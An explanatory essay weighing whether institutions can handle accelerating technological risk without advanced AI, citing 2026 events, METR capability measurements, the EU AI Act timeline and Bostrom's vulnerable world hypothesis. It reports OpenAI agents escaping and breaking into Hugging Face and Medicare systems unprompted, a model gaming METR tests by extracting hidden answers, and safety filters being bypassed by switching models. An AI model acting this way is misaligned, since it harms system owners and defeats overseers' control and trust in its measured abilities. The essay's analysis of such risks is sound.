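# Can human institutions manage accelerating technological risk without advanced AI?

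## What is being asked?

Technological risk is the chance that a technology will do serious harm, through accidents, deliberate misuse or the side effects of ordinary use. Societies have so far managed such risks through human institutions. People disagree over whether those institutions can keep up as technology develops faster, or will need help from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They also disagree over the downsides of relying on that help.

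Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took more than 17,000 recorded actions there, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. The agents came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which disclosed their escape on July 21. Researchers later traced the agents' probing of Hugging Face back to May 13, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI did not detect the probing at the time.

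Unaided institutions are governments, courts, companies, scientific bodies and treaties in which people do the analysis and make the decisions. They may use ordinary software but not advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across much intellectual work. Superintelligence is advanced AI that is far more capable than any person. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem.

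Institutions respond slowly for several reasons, and AI could help with only some of them. Jauns.lv's *Kurš kuru kontrolē*, a Latvian commentary, gives the dates of another incident. On June 18, 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, in a letter to a shared email address, and the news took until about September 19 to reach the prime minister. The slowest step of a process, its bottleneck, limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Better monitoring software might have helped OpenAI discover the break-in sooner, but it would not have made anyone pass on the news faster after that.

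### Grades of AI aid

"With AI" can mean very different amounts of help. A narrow tool does one job, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens or watching for signs that a virus is spreading. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, recommends both. A health ministry that uses them still counts as working without advanced AI, because neither tool comes near the breadth of a skilled person. A general assistant drafts, summarises and answers questions on almost any subject, but a person reads the output and decides what to do with it.

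An autonomous agent goes further by working towards a given goal through many steps, running programs and contacting other systems, without a person approving each one. This grade is recent. According to WPXI's news report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 2026), the public knew AI two years earlier mainly for looking things up and making images, whereas the leading models now solve complex, multistep problems independently. Superintelligence, the last grade, does not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among those who expect the most from it, imagines in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it could advise on world-scale decisions, help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons.

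The answer can differ for each grade of AI. Someone might reasonably think that narrow tools are enough for spotting epidemics, that agents are necessary for defending computer networks against attacks that unfold over a weekend, and that superintelligence is too dangerous to use for any purpose. The dangers also need not rise in step with the benefits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argued that AI need only be better than every human expert for its owners to copy it into billions of artificial workers, and that it could start "steamrolling existing institutions" even before that. This is a conjecture from a simple model of economic growth. But if it is right, institutions will come under strain well before AI can provide the kind of help that Bostrom has in mind.

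### Background risk and transition risk

Much of the disagreement comes down to how people compare two shapes of danger. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe per year that persists as long as the world stays in its present vulnerable condition. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe in passing to a new condition, such as a world with superintelligence. (Bostrom's earlier terms, still common, are state risk and step risk.)

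He explains the difference through a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of dying on any given day is small, but it keeps rising and adds up over time. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting might make sense if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available, but every week of waiting adds to the danger from the disease.

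The choice depends heavily on the background risk, meaning the yearly chance of catastrophe without advanced AI. Suppose the transition to advanced AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. A background risk of 0.1% a year would take about 51 years to add up to the same 5%, while a risk of 1% a year would take about five. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. But two people who agree about the danger of the transition can still disagree about whether to make it, because one thinks the background risk is much higher.

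One dispute is whether humanity is already in danger without superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told WPXI that building superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette", a game whose player would be safe if he didn't play. Bostrom rejects that comparison because he thinks the world already faces a background risk that seems likely to grow. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) summarise the wider claim behind this view, which they trace to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, among others. The claim is that technological progress has raised the risk of existential catastrophe, especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI, and that humanity is living through a "time of perils" in which it will either secure stability or perish. AI is on that list, so the proposed remedy is also one of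 the dangers.

The medical comparison has two further weak points. First, it assumes that a successful operation cures the patient, but some transitions leave the world permanently worse off. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, raised the background risk to humanity, and that risk has remained higher ever since. Second, most of the disease in Bostrom's account is ordinary death. He counts the 170,000 people who die every day of illness, ageing and other causes, and he reasons from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. A reader could accept his case for the operation on behalf of the old and the ill while thinking that institutions can handle pathogens and nuclear weapons without advanced AI.

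The order in which technologies arrive matters too. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom named the idea in 2002, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed it at greater length in *Differential technology development*. Bostrom's original passage, which Nielsen reproduces and annotates in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), gives the example of promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Forethought points out that one organisation can often speed up a protective tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take agreement among many. It adds that when AI is moving fast, a gain of a few months might be enough to reverse the order. But it is hard to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes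 that even a missile shield could make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's passage included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it would help against other dangers. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, though he has come to think it plausible that it may prove essential to protection.

### Three positions

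People who think institutions can cope claim that partial control is often enough; they do not usually claim that institutions are quick or that their rules are watertight. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that for ozone-destroying chemicals "imperfectly enforceable regulation may be all we need". Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Others put their hope in reform. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, wants democratic institutions to act faster. A record of dangers that people recognised and contained in time, and not just by luck, would support this position, as would a reform that measurably shortened a response. Repeated cases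 in which officials knew of a danger, had the means to deal with it and still acted too late would count against it.

The opposing camp argues that institutions cannot cope without AI because new dangers will demand more analysis and faster agreement than human experts can supply. Some add Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that a future invention might make mass destruction so easy that ordinary policing could not prevent it. Forethought groups the AI tools that could help by function. AI forecasts could reveal a danger sooner. Automated negotiators could search for deals that hurried diplomats miss, and AI arms inspectors might check compliance with a treaty without leaking the secrets they see. Other tools would address particular problems directly, for example by monitoring pathogens or securing computer systems. The camp needs evidence that AI eases whatever is limiting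 institutions, since a system that forecasts better than the experts adds little if no ministry acts on the forecast. The evidence should also compare AI with skilled people who have ordinary software and more money, rather than with institutions as neglected as they often are.

Others think that AI only moves the risk. They worry about risk transfer, in which a measure lowers one risk while creating or raising another. The new risk might be misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It might be correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. It can also be a plain mistake that people trust too much, which does not require superintelligence. Jauns.lv retells a CNN report that in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship that an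 intelligence report said was carrying parts for a nuclear programme. Aircraft were already in the air when it emerged that an analyst had written the intelligence report with a general AI assistant, which had misidentified the cargo.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who take the most severe view of AI's dangers, think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom. They want nations to ban advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. But they also have limited faith in unaided people. Bostrom reports that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to see the planet through the danger. People who don't oppose AI can worry about risk transfer too. Forethought grants that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making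 binding commitments could start a race to extort others.

To test the claim that protective AI merely transfers risk, researchers would have to compare the harm it causes, including near misses, with the harm it prevents. If total harm fell over years of use, that would weaken the claim for AI at the level of capability in use. It would provide much less evidence about superintelligence, where the feared failure might happen only once.

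### AI as remedy and as danger

In 2026, AI is already used for both attack and defense. An AI system that sorts security alerts detected the July attack on Hugging Face, and AI agents then reconstructed the attackers' movements in hours, which the company says would normally have taken days. Its staff had first tried leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, according to The Decoder. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) describes the same development across the security industry, where attackers and rogue agents act faster than people can respond without AI. Some of the firms promoting AI as the solution also sell it. So "unaided" is now a matter of degree. A security team can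 use AI only for alerts, let it do the analysis while people decide, or let agents act by themselves.

AI is also among the fastest-moving risks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of the computer-security tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. It found that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on November 30, 2026, that he hopes to secure an international agreement on AI at a G20 summit in November 2027. At one doubling every five months, task length would grow about fivefold by then. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*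 reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait for the summit. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That figure counts reported attacks, and part of the rise may be because victims and investigators are recognising AI's role more often.

The question therefore covers two tasks, managing risks other than AI and managing AI. In a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, AI is an optional aid, and it makes sense to ask how well people would do without it. When AI is itself the danger, institutions must direct and restrain the companies that build it, and "without AI" has the narrower meaning of overseeing AI systems without using other AI systems to police them. The AI Security Institute is doubtful about oversight in general. In the letter that Burnham cited, it said that present safety techniques have "significant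 limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems, though it called itself "highly uncertain" about whether AI will outpace people's ability to control it. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other, and the two can conflict, because a government that uses stronger AI against pathogens has more AI to control.

Optimists about institutions apply their case to AI as well. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call it premature to give up on policy even if AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists measures that might pass the US Congress with large majorities, including better protection against the theft of AI models. It admits that a strong general law would be hard to pass, because President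 Trump opposes binding rules and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The accord that he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Companies can also restrain themselves without using AI, since delaying a model takes only a decision by the people in charge. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic, one of those companies, said that it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

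## Why might human judgement and government be too slow?

Anthropic's six-week delay required a decision by only a few people in one company. Most dangers from technology require many more people to notice a problem, agree on what it is and act together. Writers who doubt that people can do this in time point first to individual psychology and then to how government works. Some add that a future invention could leave individuals and governments no time to respond.

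### Individual judgement

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews dozens of experiments in which people misjudged dangers in predictable ways. Some show scope neglect, the tendency to value a small good and a much larger one of the same kind almost equally. In one study, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets so that migrating birds wouldn't drown. People told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. In another study, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, but the amount people were willing to pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

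Later work has softened this result. Richard Carson, who co-wrote the drinking-water study, reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that most detected some response to scope. So people seem to respond to larger numbers, but much less than proportionally. The surveys also asked what members of the public would pay, whereas a health ministry that multiplies expected deaths by a standard value per life avoids this particular mistake.

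People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a rising series, such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Five more steps take that series to about 22,000. Often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the right figure, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same error outside the laboratory, among Americans who in March 2020 thought that the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly. In this case, warning people about the error raised their estimates and their support for social distancing.

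People seem to underestimate some rare dangers and overestimate others. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where people refused insurance even when it was heavily subsidised and treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees stopped the smaller floods, which made people less careful, and the average yearly damage went up. He also cites a study in which people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur.

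An experiment by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) accounts for much of the difference. They offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by drawing samples on a computer. The second group took it more often because the big loss rarely or never appeared in a short run of samples. Wulff and colleagues confirmed this gap in a 2018 meta-analysis, though its size depended on the kind of choice. People seem to overrate a rare danger described to them and underrate one they know only through uneventful experience. Yudkowsky expects them to underestimate the risk of extinction, which nobody has lived through. He also complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, which could push estimates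 of the danger from AI upward.

Experts make some of these errors too. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the problem went deeper than faulty estimates. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but can kill a hundred thousand people with a bomb without doing either. Anders held that an event can be too large to trigger the feelings that would normally restrain whoever causes it. He proposed stretching the moral imagination through deliberate exercise.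 Scope neglect, as measured in studies, is close to what he described, although a survey about birds cannot show how an official would behave with a real weapon.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they do than for harm they allow, and less responsible when many others share the blame. These habits did limited damage when one person could hurt only a few, but modern technology has greatly increased the harm people can do, and great harm is generally easier to do than equally great good. Persson and Savulescu add that democracies can't easily correct for this because voters have the same dispositions and will resist sacrifices for strangers or later generations.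 They conclude that societies should look into moral enhancement, including drugs or genetic changes if researchers find safe ones.

John Harris, another philosopher, objected that such treatment would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that better reasoning is the proper route to better conduct. The same flawed people would also have to design and distribute the treatment, and those most likely to cause a catastrophe would be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis also complicates the case for AI, because it concerns motives. Someone who accepts it has a reason to doubt that better analysis, from people or machines, would be enough. In an earlier paper (2008), they warned that raising intelligence without improving morals could make things worse by giving more people the means to cause mass harm.

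### Delays in government

Groups introduce errors of their own, even though institutions exist partly to correct the errors of individuals. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which smoke seeped under a door. Of the people alone in the room, 75% reported it, but only 38% of groups of three unsuspecting people did, because each person looked at the others and saw no alarm. Something similar may happen with public problems. *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, a blog post, describes a study in which the larger and more complex a problem looked, the more inclined people were to avoid learning about it and to trust government to handle it. If officials in turn wait for public demand, nobody addresses the problem.

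In a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, Gary Marchant, a legal scholar who helped to popularise the term "pacing problem", gave two reasons why law falls behind technology. Many laws are based on a static view of society and technology, so they fit less well as technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to adjust as procedures and legal challenges have piled up. More staff might reduce some of these delays, but would do little about statutes whose categories are out of date.

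Acting earlier is also difficult, for a reason David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car judged dust from untarred roads to be the most serious problem. Better forecasting would ease the dilemma, and it is one of the main hopes for AI. Collingridge put little faith in forecasts and recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can still reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

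Agreement also takes time. Political scientists use "veto point" for any stage at which someone can block a law. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as the number of people with a veto grows and their aims diverge. A bill that must pass seven such stages, with an independent 90% chance at each, has only a 48% chance of passing them all. Yudkowsky notes that people regularly overestimate the odds of chains like this. International agreements add the problem of collective action, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by letting others do the work. For example, a country that promptly reports a new disease may lose trade and tourists, while its neighbours get most of the benefit of the warning.

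The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon combined several of these difficulties in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He defines ingenuity as ideas, new or not, that people can apply to practical problems. As societies become denser, faster and more closely connected, they need more ingenuity, and the supply may fall behind. He separates technical ingenuity, such as a new vaccine, from social ingenuity, such as the laws and organisations that get a vaccine developed, paid for and delivered. A society that runs short of social ingenuity will have trouble producing or using the technical kind. AI could plausibly add a great deal of technical ingenuity. It is much less clear whether AI can add social ingenuity, since interest groups may block an arrangement that everyone understands.

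The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, offers a way to measure how slowly governments respond to a technological risk, in this case AI itself. The Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select staff and those that banks use to judge borrowers. In July 2026 an amending law postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

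| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 63 |
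| December 2, 2027 | New date for those duties | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 87 |

Most of the high-risk duties will thus take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. Passing the law took roughly half of that time. The rest comes after lawmakers had agreed on what they wanted, and the Commission justified the postponement largely by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. AI might help people draft standards faster, but it would help much less with business lobbying for lighter duties, which also contributed to the delay.

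The slow timetable also had a benefit. The EU's 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers were able to add duties for them because the bill was still open when such models became famous. Had the EU finished within a year, it would have had a law in force sooner but would have needed to amend it almost at once.

Inspection of the companies that build advanced AI has also moved slowly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits are still being worked out through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Meanwhile, outside inspectors see only what each company chooses to show them.

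### How fast is AI moving?

A delay in government matters more when the thing it is trying to control grows in the meantime. The usual measure of AI's growth is the length of the tasks it can complete, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

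METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent measurements put the doubling time near four months. A quantity that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years and grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold. The 16-month postponement of Europe's high-risk duties is long enough for a 16-fold increase at the faster rate and about a fivefold increase at the slower one.

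The pace may also be changing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers who had spent 11 weeks at the company examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the findings, Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. If a doubled pace carried over to task length, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months, and task length would grow about 262,000-fold in three years. This calculation illustrates how much a three-year extrapolation depends on the growth rate, which METR can estimate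 only roughly, and should not be taken as a forecast.

Outsiders can't check the central evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. But the technology writer Ramez Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it.

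METR's latest results, of November 20, 2026, show fast progress in AI that is also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Dealing with a new technological danger requires a lot of this kind of judgement, so AI may for some years add to the dangers faster than it adds to the wisdom available for handling them.

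Success on test tasks also overstates success at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the two by horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of four hours on METR's tasks in early 2026. On real tasks inside AI companies, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustments in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. But performance on real work is improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

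Cheating also complicates the measurement of time horizons. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests or extracted hidden answers, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure risk, which depends on what the task is, how much harm it could do, who can use the model, what the model does without instructions and how good the defences are. An AI system that can do an hour of expert work could be more dangerous than one that can do a month of bookkeeping alone, if that hour gives a poisoner the expertise they lacked. The ability to do longer tasks also helps defenders, for instance in finding software flaws before attackers do. A 512-fold increase in task length might therefore come with a large increase in danger, a small one or none. But it does suggest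 that rules written around what models can do today will be out of date sooner than lawmakers are used to.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Slow government could be disastrous if a new danger left no time to recover, a possibility Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way of putting them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

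He imagines, for example, that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist who first realises this cannot warn colleagues without spreading the secret. A government that bans nuclear physics cannot explain why, and students will guess the reason. Glass, metal and batteries are everywhere, so confiscating them would take years. Meanwhile, some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But nobody knew that before investigating, and bombs could have turned out to be easy to make.

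Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, which is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The semi-anarchic condition is the world's current state, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone abhors, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to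 themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and they call for different responses.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, in every country |
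| 2a | Powerful actors gain an incentive to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology does devastating harm that nobody intended or expected | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Greater caution, if later users are cautious too |

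Bostrom first considers milder remedies. He thinks stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing selected dangerous technologies gives people more time but doesn't remove a lasting vulnerability. He concludes that a general solution would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious and decide whether to intervene. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of global output.

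AI would remedy only part of the problem, and the role Bostrom gives it falls far short of superintelligence. It could monitor video that no police force could afford to watch, but it would not persuade rival states to accept a common authority. Bostrom observes that decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited disarmament, even though every side accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. More analysis would not obviously have changed that. Bostrom also worries that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread online within hours or days. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

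To illustrate the policing argument, suppose that a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year. That gives one expected attempt per decade. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Police who stopped nine attempts in ten would cut the chance of a successful one in that decade to about 10%. Over a century, however, there would be ten expected attempts, and keeping the chance of even one success below 1% would mean stopping 999 in every 1,000, which few institutions of any kind are reliable enough to do.

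These numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The ten-year chance of at least one attempt falls from 63% to 1% if only one capable person in a billion would try each year, and rises above 99.9% if one in a million would. Nobody has data that could show the true rate, because people who would attack a crowd might not attempt to end civilisation, and willingness may change once the means exist. An attempt can also fail, for example through incompetence.

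In the example above, halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the ten-year chance from 63% to 39%. But Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the overall risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because he does not know how destructive the technology would be. Devastation might take one attacker or many thousands, and halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes between 5% and 10% of the risk, which matches his estimate.

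Critics can also reply that defences improve. Bostrom allows that vaccines, better masks or sensors might close a vulnerability some years after it opened. The example should then assume that the chance of success per attempt falls over time instead of staying constant. The outcome would depend on whether protection arrived soon enough and whether it is possible at all, which he doubts for nuclear weapons.

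Bostrom says the surveillance itself could also help despots survive rebellion and majorities crush unpopular ways of life, and that a world government in the wrong hands might end political progress permanently. He also thinks greater control at home could make wars between states more likely, since modern states have used such control to conscript and tax for war. He explicitly leaves the overall balance open. This is what the previous section called risk transfer, and the new risk could be as permanent as the one it replaces.

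Error rates are a problem even for an honest government. A system that watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year would produce eight million false alarms a year. If there were one genuine attempt every ten years, officers would have to clear 80 million innocent people for each real plotter. If the system watched only the million people with the dangerous ability, there would be 10,000 false alarms for each plotter, which investigators could probably manage. Bostrom similarly recommends screening staff in certain laboratories while a new technique still requires rare skills. Having fewer false alarms to investigate gives governments a strong reason to keep dangerous abilities rare, and they can do much of this through licensing and background checks, without advanced AI.

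### When is delay fatal?

Each of these arguments needs a further premise about the harm to show that slow institutions are inadequate. Suppose that a product injures the same number of people each month and that a ban would stop the injuries. A two-year delay then does twice as much damage as a one-year delay. That may be a scandal, but the ban still works when it comes. If the harm instead doubles every four months, a two-year delay does nine times the damage of a one-year delay. If the harm is also irreversible and large enough to disable the institutions that would respond, a late response cannot succeed.

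Delay is disastrous only where harm is fast, large and irreversible, and many dangers lack at least one of these properties. Biased hiring software can ruin careers, but courts can order compensation and employers can replace the software. Climate change is large and partly irreversible, but it has unfolded over decades, and a lack of time for analysis does not explain the weak response. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control and copied itself widely could have all three properties, so institutions have to prepare for such dangers in advance.

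Governments can sometimes prepare for a new technology without passing a law specific to it. General rules can cover new cases because they describe a harm or a duty without specifying the means. Someone who murders a neighbour with a newly invented chemical can be convicted under laws much older than the chemical. Liability for negligence depends on whether a person took reasonable care, which courts can judge for a self-driving car as well as for a horse and cart. Regulators can hold standing powers to ground an aircraft or recall a drug within days, even if the legislature took years to grant them. A government that legislates slowly can therefore still respond quickly, provided that the power already exists and somebody is watching for problems.

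AI exposes limits in general rules. Laws against hacking usually require that a person intended to gain access without permission. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no employee had told them to, so it is much less clear who, if anyone, committed the crime. Compensation also works only if victims survive to claim it, courts survive to award it, and the company responsible can pay. These gaps matter most for the worst dangers. For most others, a late or imperfect rule can still prevent a good deal of harm.

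## How have institutions handled dangerous technologies so far?

Unaided institutions have taken from a few minutes to more than 160 years to act on dangers they knew about. The cases below are famous and well documented rather than randomly sampled, so they show what people have managed under various conditions but can't be used to estimate a success rate.

| Case | From warning to action | Who had to cooperate | Cost of restraint or action | Result |
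|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 163 years from the first vaccine to a decision to eradicate | All countries, above all the 31 or so with constant transmission in 1967 | About $300 million | Eradicated |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 13 years | A small industry, then every government | An estimated $235 billion by 2060 | Nearly all production ended |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 23 years | Roughly 30 interested states | Doing without a powerful weapon | Nine nuclear states |
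| Soviet biological weapons | 13 years from a fatal leak to an admission | One government | Giving up a secret military advantage | Treaty breached for almost two decades |
| Greenhouse gases | 27 years to a first treaty | Every country and billions of consumers | Replacing most of the world's energy supply | Emissions up by about two thirds since 1990 |
| False nuclear alarm, 1979 | Minutes | A few officers | Less time to retaliate, had the attack been real | No launch |
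| Mirror life | 19 months to a US funding ban | A few laboratories | Few known benefits forgone | Nobody has built it |

### Smallpox, ozone and the bomb

Smallpox was a natural disease, not a technology, but its eradication is the clearest case of governments eliminating a mass killer. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796. The World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate the disease only in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, and put serious money into the campaign only from 1967, when there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year. Health workers first tried to vaccinate whole populations, then found that they could stop an outbreak with far fewer doses by tracing and vaccinating each patient's contacts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, puts the cost of the campaign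 at about $300 million. The disease had been costing the world more than $1 billion a year.

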